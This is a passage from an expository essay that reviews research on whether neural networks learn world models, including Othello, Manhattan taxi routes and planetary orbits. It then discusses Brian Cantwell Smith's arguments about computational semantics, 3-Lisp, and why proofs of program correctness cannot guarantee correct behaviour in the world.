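Even a probe that beats every comparison shows only that information is present. The network may never use it. Li and colleagues tested this with an intervention:

1. They gave the network part of a game and used the probe to read off the board.
2. They chose one square, say a white one, and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read it as black. The list of moves stayed the same.
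3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers still drew on unaltered information from earlier moves and partly undid the change.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Over 1,000 trials, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. If its predictions had stayed as they were before the intervention, the average would have been 2.68. Another 1,000 trials used altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if its predictions had not changed. These trials are especially convincing because the network can't have learned its responses to such boards from the training games.

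The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong feature, the colour of the piece on each square. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each square by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe identifies the state of the board with more than 99 percent accuracy, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes later work that found linear representations of the board even in single-layer networks. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers tested for a different feature from the one the network uses.

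The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. If "understanding" means only that, the network understands Othello boards. Calling the representation a "world model" doesn't justify attributing anything more to the network.

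### Taxi routes without a coherent map

A high rate of legal moves also doesn't prove that a model tracks the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that chose columns at random and kept no record of the game would move legally in more than 99 percent of positions.

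Vafa and colleagues tried a stricter test on three networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. For pairs of places that were not in their training data, the networks produced valid routes between 96 and 99 percent of the time. The first network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

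The stricter test has two parts. One checks whether the network *merges* histories that lead to the same state. For example, a taxi can reach the same corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. If the destination is also the same, the same onward routes are possible, so the network should allow the same continuations after both histories. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1 percent. They generated 30 continuations that the network allowed after one history, and counted a failure if it ruled out any of them after the other.

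The network should also *separate* histories that lead to different states. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about finite-state machines, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may have to be several moves long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference. The table gives the share of real differences that each network reproduced.

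| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current corner | Merges equivalent histories | Real differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three networks appear to have learned the map by the measures in the first two columns, but only the third appears to have come close by those in the last two. Even that network merged equivalent histories only half the time, although it passed the merging test every time when the researchers looked just one turn ahead.

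The last column may make the networks trained on shortest routes look somewhat worse than they are. Their training encouraged them to give a low probability to any turn that leads away from the destination, even where the street exists, and the test counts such turns as ruled out. This can't explain their poor merging, because the best route onward is the same after both histories.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The maps still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and inserted random mistakes as often as the network made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the flaws in the networks'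 maps.

To test whether this mattered, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, forcing a detour but always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
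| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training data may matter more to these failures than the faulty maps to which Vafa and colleagues attribute them. The network trained on random routes also implied an incoherent map, yet it performed well on all but the most frequent detours. A network trained only on shortest routes has seen no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The random routes were both more varied and about thirty times as numerous, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

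The streets never changed in this experiment, so the detours test only the ability to recover from a wrong turn. A driver can do that with an accurate map, but she needs new information to learn that a bridge has closed.

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games treated equivalent histories as the same 98 percent of the time, and 97 percent of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced one move in ten with another legal move. The network trained on championship games almost never treated equivalent histories as the same, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal after the same replacements. Yet Li and colleagues had used probes to read the board fairly well from both networks.

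### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn about this force.

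They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on planets. By Newton's law, this force is

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network's states already represented masses and distances, it should have needed few examples to learn this.

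The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran them through a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the program found Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover it.

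In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues tested what Othello networks carry over to new tasks. They gave random labels to about 100 positions, trained copies of a network on those labels, and looked at which other positions the copies labelled alike. The copies tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves. The researchers conclude that the networks rely on whatever is enough to work out legal moves rather than on the whole board.

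This result and the earlier one, that a network trained on random games separates boards almost perfectly, can both hold. The earlier tests concerned moves in Othello, while the later ones concerned what a network learns most easily from a few new examples. A network could track the board for its original task and make little use of it elsewhere. It still makes some use of the board on new tasks. When researchers trained networks to report which player had more discs, one that had already learned Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, and one starting from scratch was right 75.4 percent of the time. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. But people often want to use a trained network for purposes its training didn't cover.

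Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own label. The labels didn't indicate which intervals were neighbours, so the network had to learn this from the data, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues plotted the network's representation of a circular orbit, they got four blurred clouds of points. A network with such poor information about positions can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. For a simpler experiment, their formula implies that doubling the number of labels requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

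Liu and colleagues replaced the labels with numerical coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces. Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one over a short interval, so limiting the input encourages the network to represent the force.

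This is good evidence that such networks can learn physical laws. It also supports Vafa and colleagues' main point, since the ellipse network and the force network both predict orbits and differ only in their internal models. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple and general, but they already knew that Newton's law depends only on recent positions when they restricted the network's input. Scientists looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to choose.

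### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. An *agent* is a system that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The theorem shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model gives the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each other state.

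The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can see the whole state at every step. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate that measures the agent's competence.

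A simplified example shows how the proof gets probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70 percent of the time. Researchers tell the agent to pull it ten times and to choose a goal before it starts, either that the gate opens more than *k* times or that it opens at most *k* times. A good agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or more. The researchers can see where the choice switches and estimate the probability as 7 out of 10, without looking inside the agent.

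If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem says that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that performs as well as possible on goals with up to 51 subgoals, the estimate of a 0.5 probability is within 0.1 of the true value. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of one half if it handles 101 subgoals. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. For the first agent, the error on a probability of 0.01 could be 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be badly wrong about the probability of a rare accident.

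Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, even to perform perfectly. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a loosely related result. An Othello network represented the board much worse when its training discouraged calculations that help only with later moves. That network also predicted moves worse, and the researchers want more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

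Richens and colleagues tested agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average. These models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to simulate its environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Drawing a street map from a taxi network's routes has the same limit. Li and colleagues, by contrast, changed a network's internal representation of the board and found that its predictions changed. The two approaches complement each other, since an intervention can show that a network uses a representation without showing that the representation is accurate everywhere.

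The taxi networks are not counterexamples to the theorem, because those trained on shortest routes failed after small detours and so lack the broad competence it requires. To apply the theorem to a real system, engineers have to show that the system has this competence and that their list of states includes everything that affects what happens next. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which brings it closer to ordinary conditions.

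### From small networks to large ones

*From Tokens to States* presents the Othello board as a small example of something that also happens in large language models. It cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used linear probes to read geographical locations and dates from the internal states of Meta's language model Llama-2. Such results need Garg's comparison with what can be predicted from the text alone, because a place name may already be a strong clue to where the place is.

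Tests of language models' behaviour have been less favourable, though they are now dated. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. Two sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements open should also permit the same further statements, but GPT-4 treated such sets consistently only 21 percent of the time. The best model did so 53 percent of the time. In the 2025 orbit study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions and a few values of the force on it, and had to estimate the missing values. Most of their estimates were poor, though the prompt didn't identify the values as forces.

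A language model can also form an internal model of something that first appears in its prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives models prompts from which they can infer the layout of a small network of locations, then sets them a different task on that layout. The paper counts something as a world model only if a probe can find it and intervening on it changes the model's predictions. A few worked examples led the models to use their representation of the layout. This kind of internal model can change with the prompt, without retraining, whereas the taxi networks had no such way to take in a new street plan.

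Language models can also predict what happens next in a simulated text world, such as a game played by typing commands. *From Word to World* (2025) found strong evidence that they can do this well enough to help other systems learn. Their reliability depended on how complex the environment was and how well the training data covered the behaviour they would meet. Training on random routes gave the taxi network a similar advantage in coverage.

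In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network links words to things by tracing how information about a scene affects the words the network predicts. They found the link mainly in the middle layers, where components called *attention heads* gather information from earlier parts of the input. The link also appeared in conversations that included images. It appeared in two types of network, but not in the older one-directional LSTM, which has no attention heads.

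Wu and colleagues describe this as evidence that grounding can emerge without anyone training for it. They traced a connection between a network's input about a scene and its words. This connection does not establish whether the states involved refer to the scene itself, for the reason Coelho Mollo and Millière gave when they discussed Harnad's copies of horses. Engineers might still be able to use the result to check whether a model's description of a photograph depends on the photograph or only on the words before it.

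The methods used on small networks carry over to large ones better than the particular findings do. A large language model's training text includes Newton's law and many descriptions of Manhattan, so researchers can't predict its failures from those of a network trained only on coordinates or directions. The merging and separating tests still require researchers to know which histories lead to the same state. They can work this out for Othello or a street map, but nobody has a complete list of the possible states for a conversation about a patient's symptoms, so researchers can test only the cases they think of.

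## What "semantics" means inside computing

Computer scientists who study the semantics of programs usually take a program's semantics to be what it makes a computer do. They seldom compare a program with the world, as Vafa and colleagues did when they drew the street maps implied by their taxi networks and compared them with Manhattan.

In a late draft of *Computational Reflections*, Smith argued that a theory of computing needs a second relation, between a machine's states and what those states are about. He had worked on the problem since designing a programming language around 1980. He died in 2025, and MIT Press published the finished book in May 2026.

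### One line of payroll code

Suppose Robin earns $5,000 a month, and a payroll program runs this line:

`robin.monthly_pay = 4000`

A computer scientist would define the semantics of this line as a rule for turning one state of the machine's memory into another. After the line runs, the `monthly_pay` entry in Robin's record holds 4000, and the rest of memory is unchanged. Such rules are exact, and people can use them to prove that two programs always behave alike.

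Robin would say that the line cut her pay by $1,000. In the draft, Smith uses a change like this to show that the rule covers Robin's record but not Robin herself. He uses "semantics-C" for what a piece of code makes the machine do, the computer scientist's sense of the word, and "semantics-L" for what the code is about, the sense used in logic and the study of language.

The computer's memory and Robin's pay can change independently. If a tester runs the line on a copy of the payroll files, memory changes just as it would with the real files, but Robin's pay stays the same. If her employer signs a new contract with her and nobody updates the record, her pay changes and the memory doesn't.

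A program can also give an answer that is correct in one sense and wrong in the other. Just after submitting his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, the philosopher John Haugeland was listed as a student in a course he was teaching. Smith considers a university computer that labels students by student number and instructors by personnel number, which would give Haugeland two labels. A program that checks whether the course's instructor is also one of its students compares the labels, finds no match, and answers FALSE. That answer is wrong about Haugeland, but it is what the semantics of the programming language requires. A room-booking program might make the same mistake and look for a room with one more chair than the class needs.

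The opposite error occurs if Michigan State and Montana State share the label `MSU`. The program will then report that a Michigan State student and a Montana State student attend the same university.

Smith objects that computer scientists now use "reference" and "meaning" for relations among labels and records, so they have no technical term left for the relation that went wrong, the one between the records and the world. He doesn't expect a theory to prevent bad data, just as logic doesn't prevent people from starting with false premises.

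### How 3-Lisp separates names from results

Smith came to this distinction by trying to build programs that could describe themselves. In the 1970s he joined a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that was designing KRL, a language for representing knowledge. As an exercise, he tried to describe KRL's own data structures in KRL, which exposed inconsistencies in the language. He took the idea further in his 1982 MIT doctoral dissertation, for which he designed the language 3-Lisp.

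3-Lisp programs are capable of *reflection*, which means they can represent their own running and act on that representation. An ordinary program usually stops with an error if it reaches a variable that has no value. A 3-Lisp program could instead pause its calculation, examine which expression it had reached, what its variables stood for and what remained to be done, and then supply the missing value and carry on.

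Reflection, as Smith defines it, requires a system to represent both what its states are about and what they make it do. The system must also be able to change both by acting on its description of them, so storing that description in memory is not enough.

A program like this deals with both its own symbols and the things they name, so it must not confuse the two. Smith found that standard Lisp, the language family he started from, does confuse them. In Lisp, `(+ 2 3)` means two plus three. Adding a quotation mark in front, as in `'(+ 2 3)`, names the expression itself, much as "Paris" in quotation marks names a word and not a city. Likewise, `3` names the number three, while `'3` names the numeral, a mark that a machine can store.

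Lisp systems *evaluate* expressions, meaning they work out a result and return it. The table compares the results in standard Lisp and 3-Lisp. The operation `car` returns the first item of a list.

| Expression | What it names | Standard Lisp returns | 3-Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 2 3)` | the number five | `5` | `5` |
| `3` | the number three | `3` | `3` |
| `'3` | the numeral `3` | `3` | `'3` |
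| `(car '(A B C))` | the symbol `A` | `A` | `'A` |

A machine can't return the number five, because numbers are abstract and have no location. So for `(+ 2 3)`, standard Lisp returns a simpler expression that also names five. But numerals and symbols are patterns in memory, which a machine can return, so for `'3` and `(car '(A B C))`, standard Lisp returns the thing the expression names. Lisp programmers call the result a "value" in all four rows, although it is sometimes a simpler name for a thing and sometimes the thing itself.

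Smith first separated these in a language named 2-Lisp, which became the basis for 3-Lisp. He dropped the word "value" and used two notions in its place. *Designation* is the relation between an expression and what it names, which could be a number, a person or another expression. *Simplification* is what the machine does when it replaces an expression with a simpler one. Let φ(*e*) be what an expression *e* designates, and let ψ(*e*) be the expression that the machine returns. In 2-Lisp and 3-Lisp,

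φ(ψ(*e*)) = φ(*e*)

which means that the result always names the same thing as the original expression. Simplifying `(+ 2 3)` to `5` follows this rule because both expressions name the number five. Standard Lisp breaks it by turning `'3` into `3`, since `'3` names a numeral and `3` names a number.

This causes trouble as soon as a program has to describe itself. For example, the natural way to record that the numeral `3` represents the number three is `(represents '3 3)`. But standard Lisp would evaluate `'3` first and turn the statement into `(represents 3 3)`, the false claim that something represents itself.

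But 3-Lisp's strictness made it hard to use. A programmer who writes `(+ '3 4)` has asked for the sum of a numeral and a number. Standard Lisp returns 7, while 3-Lisp rejects the expression. In the draft, Smith admits that the language was unusable for practical purposes. He had expected other computer scientists to find the separation of designation from simplification obviously sensible, but says they found it unintelligible. Java and Ruby later acquired simple forms of reflection, but the separation did not catch on.

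### Chains of representation

By 1987 Smith had come to think that the standard tools of logic were too rigid for computing. One was the sharp line between using a symbol and talking about it, on which he had built 3-Lisp. Another was the practice of putting a language on one side, a world on the other, and a single mapping between them. In "The Correspondence Continuum" he argued that representation in computers comes in long chains, where the thing represented may also represent something else.

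Robin's pay is at the end of such a chain:

1. The text of the program contains the characters `robin.monthly_pay`.
2. When the program runs, those characters pick out part of a data structure, which is a pattern of bits in memory.
3. The pattern stands for the number 5,000 in an abstract model of the payroll, in which every employee has exactly one salary.
4. That part of the model stands for a situation in the world, in which an employer owes Robin $5,000 a month.

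What `robin.monthly_pay` refers to depends on what somebody wants to use the answer for. An engineer looking for a memory fault will correctly take the code to be about the bits, while an accountant will correctly take it to be about what Robin earns.

The links also behave differently. After a nightly backup there are two records of Robin's pay, but she still has one salary. The program could store her pay in dollars or in cents, which would change the bits but not the amount. A theory that mapped the code directly to Robin's salary would hide these differences and would not help anyone find which link had failed. In Haugeland's case, for example, the fault was in the abstract model, not the labels, because the model did not allow anyone to be both a student and an instructor.

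The diagram in *The Limits of Correctness* had only two links, from program to domain model and from domain model to world. In the 1987 paper, Smith wanted a general theory of correspondence that would cover any number of links and let each depend on the circumstances. He outlined this theory but did not complete it. In the draft of *Computational Reflections*, he still describes an adequate theory as an enormous task for the future. Computer scientists who keep to their narrower semantics can therefore fairly say that he has not offered a replacement.

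### Blanket mechanism

In the draft, Smith argues that computing joins meaning and mechanism, but that computer scientists have a theory only of mechanism. Much of the argument depends on the idea of an *effective* property, which is one a machine can respond to. The shape of a mark on a tape is effective, because a machine can behave differently when it reads a different shape. Being a thousand miles from Abilene is not effective, since no switch can respond to that fact as such.

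Smith uses *blanket mechanism* to mean the belief that computing consists entirely of effective states and what they cause, combined with the rule that explaining these is enough to explain computing. Smith thinks the rule does more damage than the belief, because it makes questions about Robin or Haugeland seem to lie outside the subject, so few computer scientists ever consider whether the belief is true.

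He contrasts this with logic. A theorem-proving machine responds only to the shapes of sentences. But logicians judge its rules by whether true premises always lead to true conclusions, and truth depends on what the sentences are about. They are careful to keep shape and truth separate. Suppose a system of arithmetic had the rule "accept any sentence that is true". Every truth of arithmetic would then be provable, but logicians would regard this as cheating, because a machine can't determine whether a sentence is true from its shape alone. Smith thinks logic shows that a purely mechanical process can still be judged by facts it can't respond to.

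Smith says computer scientists have, in effect, surrounded the machine with mirrors that face inwards, so that a reference to Robin is reflected back onto her record. He suggests that the habit comes from cases where it does little harm. A machine instruction to clear a memory location is *about* that location, and carrying it out *changes* that location, so what the instruction is about is almost the same as what it makes the machine do. The habit causes trouble in programs about employees, because the nearest thing to an employee inside the machine is a record.

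Computer scientists have two styles of semantics. *Operational* semantics describes the steps that a program takes on a simplified machine. *Denotational* semantics assigns the program a mathematical object, such as a function from inputs to outputs. Smith points out that computer scientists expect to be able to prove the two accounts equivalent, because both describe how the program behaves. Neither describes how the program relates to anything outside it, such as Robin. So the two styles don't correspond to proof and truth, as people who know logic tend to assume, and they don't show that computer scientists already study both relations, as outsiders may think.

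Smith's claim is too strong if it covers everyone in computing. For example, Bjørner's work on domains is about the world outside the program. Smith acknowledges that requirements engineers and the designers of knowledge representation languages also study how programs relate to the world, but he thinks their methods are too coarse to apply to individual lines of code.

Smith thinks programmers need a theory even though they already know who Robin is, and he admires how well they cope without one. He points out that masons built St Mark's in Venice centuries before anyone had a theory of forces, but nobody would now tell engineers to do without one. He also expects automatic systems to write more of the world's software, and doesn't think we can rely on them to have the same unspoken understanding as programmers.

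He suggests that a programming language could let people declare that `MSU` stands for a university in the world and explicitly state the assumption that every university has exactly one label. Anyone who wanted to show that the program gives right answers about universities would then have to cite that assumption, and others could check it.

### Computation without representation

Some philosophers disagree with Smith about what computation is. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015), which Smith cites as an opposing view, defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states according to a rule. The rule depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. It doesn't have to mention what the states stand for, so under this definition a machine can compute even if its states stand for nothing.

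One of the simple machines in Smith's draft seems to support Piccinini. It reads a row of strokes, then stops in one state if their number is odd and in another if it is even. Smith accepts that we can understand this machine without taking the strokes to stand for anything. He insists only that it must have the goal of telling odd from even. A tree's rings match its age, but we don't say the tree computes its age, because that is not what the rings are for. Piccinini also requires a function, so he can accept this point.

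Smith has a stronger case with arithmetic. The draft includes a diagram of an adding machine that fails to carry a 1, and any reader would say that the diagram is wrong. According to Smith, we say so because we take the machine's marks to stand for numbers. Piccinini could reply that the machine breaks a rule about strings of digits, which we can state without mentioning numbers. People chose the rule because they wanted to add. That explains why they built the machine, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to represent numbers to compute.

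Smith also argues that calling something a program already involves interpretation. Suppose we divide a computer's memory into two parts and change the contents of one. We might describe this as running the same program on different data, or a different program on the same data. Smith thinks the bits alone don't determine which description is right, much as the voltages didn't determine whether the gate was AND or OR. That is true, but the rest of the machine may determine it. An ordinary processor fetches instructions from some places and the numbers to work on from others, and an engineer could discover this without knowing what the numbers stand for.

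Piccinini's definition of computation seems to withstand these arguments, and it also allows representation to be explained by computation. But a payroll program can fully satisfy the definition and still pay Robin the wrong amount. To explain that mistake, we need to know whose pay the record is about.

### Rapaport's defence of syntax

Searle once asked whether anyone would say outright that syntax, the rules and relations among symbols, is the same as meaning. Rapaport said he would. He had developed a theory of "syntactic semantics" in response to Searle's Chinese room argument.

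Semantics normally relates symbols to things of another kind. Rapaport argues that someone who understands the word "Robin" has internal representations of both the word and Robin. Both are symbols in the same system, so the relation between them is syntax. He adds that we understand one set of things by interpreting it in terms of another we already understand. This can't go on forever, so there must be something we understand only through the relations among its own parts. In his view, we can explain how a thinker understands anything using only what is available from the thinker's own point of view, without appealing to the link to the outside world.

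If Rapaport is right, computer scientists are not making the mistake Smith accuses them of. A relation between a label and a record would be semantic even though both are inside the machine.

Rapaport once had to teach students to use a spreadsheet program he had never used. His assistant told him to enter a number in each of two cells and gave him a formula to put in a third. He followed her instructions without knowing that he was adding two numbers until she told him afterwards. His theory plausibly explains what changed when she told him. He could now connect these steps, which he had not connected with anything else he knew, to everything he knew about addition.

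The theory is less convincing about mistakes. Suppose two universities have identical records, but the instructor and a student are the same person at one and different people at the other. Both computers answer FALSE, and the relations among their symbols are the same. Only one answer is wrong, and we can't tell which without looking at the people. Rapaport might reply that his theory is about understanding, which can be the same in someone who is right and someone who is mistaken. But then the theory doesn't replace the relation that Smith wants computer scientists to study.

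In his 2015 survey, Rapaport leaves open whether computing is essentially about the world. He says an algorithm could take the form "do P", where P is a procedure, or "in order to accomplish goal G, do P". He illustrates this with the philosopher Carol Cleland's example of a recipe for hollandaise sauce, which tells a cook to mix eggs and oil. Suppose that this produces the sauce on Earth, but the ingredients fail to combine on the Moon. If the recipe is only "mix eggs and oil", a cook on the Moon has carried it out successfully. If it is "make hollandaise sauce by mixing eggs and oil", she has followed every step and still failed.

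## Why a proof of correctness stops short of the world

A computer, like the cook on the Moon, can follow its instructions exactly and still not produce what people wanted. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have worked on *program verification*, proving mathematically that a program is correct. By 1985 the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it. That summer Smith presented *The Limits of Correctness* in Budapest, at a congress of physicians who campaigned against nuclear war. He argued that such proofs could not prevent a catastrophe that began with a computer's mistake.

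### The moonrise at Thule

In Smith's account, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported on 5 October 1960 that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The officers who discussed the alarm thought an attack unlikely, because the system was new, international tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

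Smith took the story from a 1972 book that cited newspaper reports, and other versions differ. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats a claim that the system gave a certainty of 99.9 percent, and says that some accounts describe officers calmly checking the equipment while others describe panic. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper report from a year or more after the event, mentions only one missile. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* describes crews fuelling missiles and officers with their fingers on buttons.

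The official histories are less dramatic. The station belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, written for the US Air Defense Command, the moon did set off an alarm at level five, the highest at the time. But the system never predicted where any missile would land, so the officers treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same explanation. It mentions echoes in one of the station's radar beams, while Ray describes the moon crossing the lower beam and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. Both histories draw on military records and are probably more reliable than the version with the fuelled missiles. That version also calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", which Ray identifies as a communications network in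 Alaska.

Smith blamed the designers' domain model, which did not include the moon. Ray's history suggests that this was only part of the problem. The station had been operating for a few days and had no tracking radar, which would have helped reduce false alarms. The Air Force had left that radar out of the first phase to save money. The planners' 1957 requirement did call for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

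Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. The next false alarms came from electrical interference, which investigators traced to vehicles near the radar reflectors and to maintenance equipment. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. Smith closed his paper by warning that "there will always be another moon-rise", and these later alarms support him better than the famous one does, because each time engineers corrected the system only after something they had not allowed for set it off.

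### From partial models to real actions

Smith's explanation of why a proof would not have helped has four steps:

1. Designers write a program in the terms of a domain model.
2. Every such model is *partial*, because nobody could think or compute about every feature of the world at once.
3. Actions are not partial. A pump that injects a drug injects it into the whole patient, including everything about the patient that the model ignores.
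4. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, and people write both in the model's terms. The proof therefore can't reveal that the model has left out something important.

The fourth step depends on the difference between a specification and a program. In Smith's example of a milk-delivery system, the specification might be to make one delivery at each store while driving the shortest possible total distance. The program has to give the route, such as four blocks north, then right, then a stop at the grocery on the corner. A proof of correctness shows that anyone who follows the route will satisfy the specification. If the map behind both doesn't show that a bridge on the route is closed, the proof is still valid, but the driver can't complete the deliveries by following the route.

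Smith therefore thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness. He proposed *relative consistency*, because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree with each other. If they disagree, engineers can't tell from the proof attempt which one to change, and in practice they usually change both.

Whether a program is correct also depends on whose intentions count. Smith imagines that the people want peace, which the president takes to require a strong defence. The Defense Department takes that to require nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals. Finally, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still not serve anyone further up the chain.

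### What {P} C {Q} establishes

The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the usual way of stating what such a proof establishes in 1969. It has the form

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program and P and Q are statements about the values in the computer's memory. It means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. Because of the words "and C finishes", a program that runs forever satisfies every statement of this form, so engineers have to prove separately that a program stops.

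Smith's factoring example shows how such a proof can succeed even though the program doesn't do what its user wanted. Someone wants a program that splits a number into two factors, and writes the specification "given N, produce A and B such that A × B = N". Smith imagines a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works. The user has a proof that the program meets the specification, gives it 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program always returns 1 and the original number.

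A much shorter program would give the same answers:

`A = 1`

`B = N`

The postcondition Q is A × B = N. To prove that it holds at the end, we work backwards and replace each variable with the value that the program gives it:

1. The second line gives B the value of N, so A × B = N will be true after that line if A × N = N is true before it.
2. The first line gives A the value 1, so A × N = N will be true after that line if 1 × N = N is true before it.
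3. 1 × N = N is true of every number, so the precondition P can simply be that N is a number.

The proof is correct, but the owner wanted factors other than 1 and N and did not put that into the specification. Smith repairs the specification by adding that neither A nor B may equal 1. A program could then answer −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. If the owner next requires both factors to be greater than 1, no program can satisfy the specification when N is a prime such as 13, so the precondition must exclude primes.

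Smith still considers proofs useful, because people who attempt one have to state precisely what they want and often find errors as they do. But the owner found this error by running the program and disliking the answer.

In the factoring example, the specification didn't match the owner's intentions, but nobody had a false belief about the world. A proof can't catch such errors either. Suppose the drug-dosing system contains the line `dose = 2 * weight`, with a postcondition that the dose in milligrams is twice the stored weight. If a nurse types a patient's weight in pounds (154) instead of kilograms (70), the program computes a dose of 308 mg instead of 140 mg. The postcondition is true in both cases because it relates one number in memory to another.

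### Specifying a refrigerator

To examine whether better specifications could solve the problem, Smith asks how a company would specify a refrigerator in a contract with an outside supplier, precisely enough that anything meeting the specification would be acceptable. The contract might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, an internal volume of half a cubic metre, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a power consumption of no more than 200 watts.

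A cold plastic bag might satisfy all of that, so the company adds that the refrigerator must be structurally sound. It must also weigh less than a ton, make little noise and not fling objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The company relies on hundreds of such properties without listing them. A human supplier infers them from common sense, but a proof covers only the properties in the specification.

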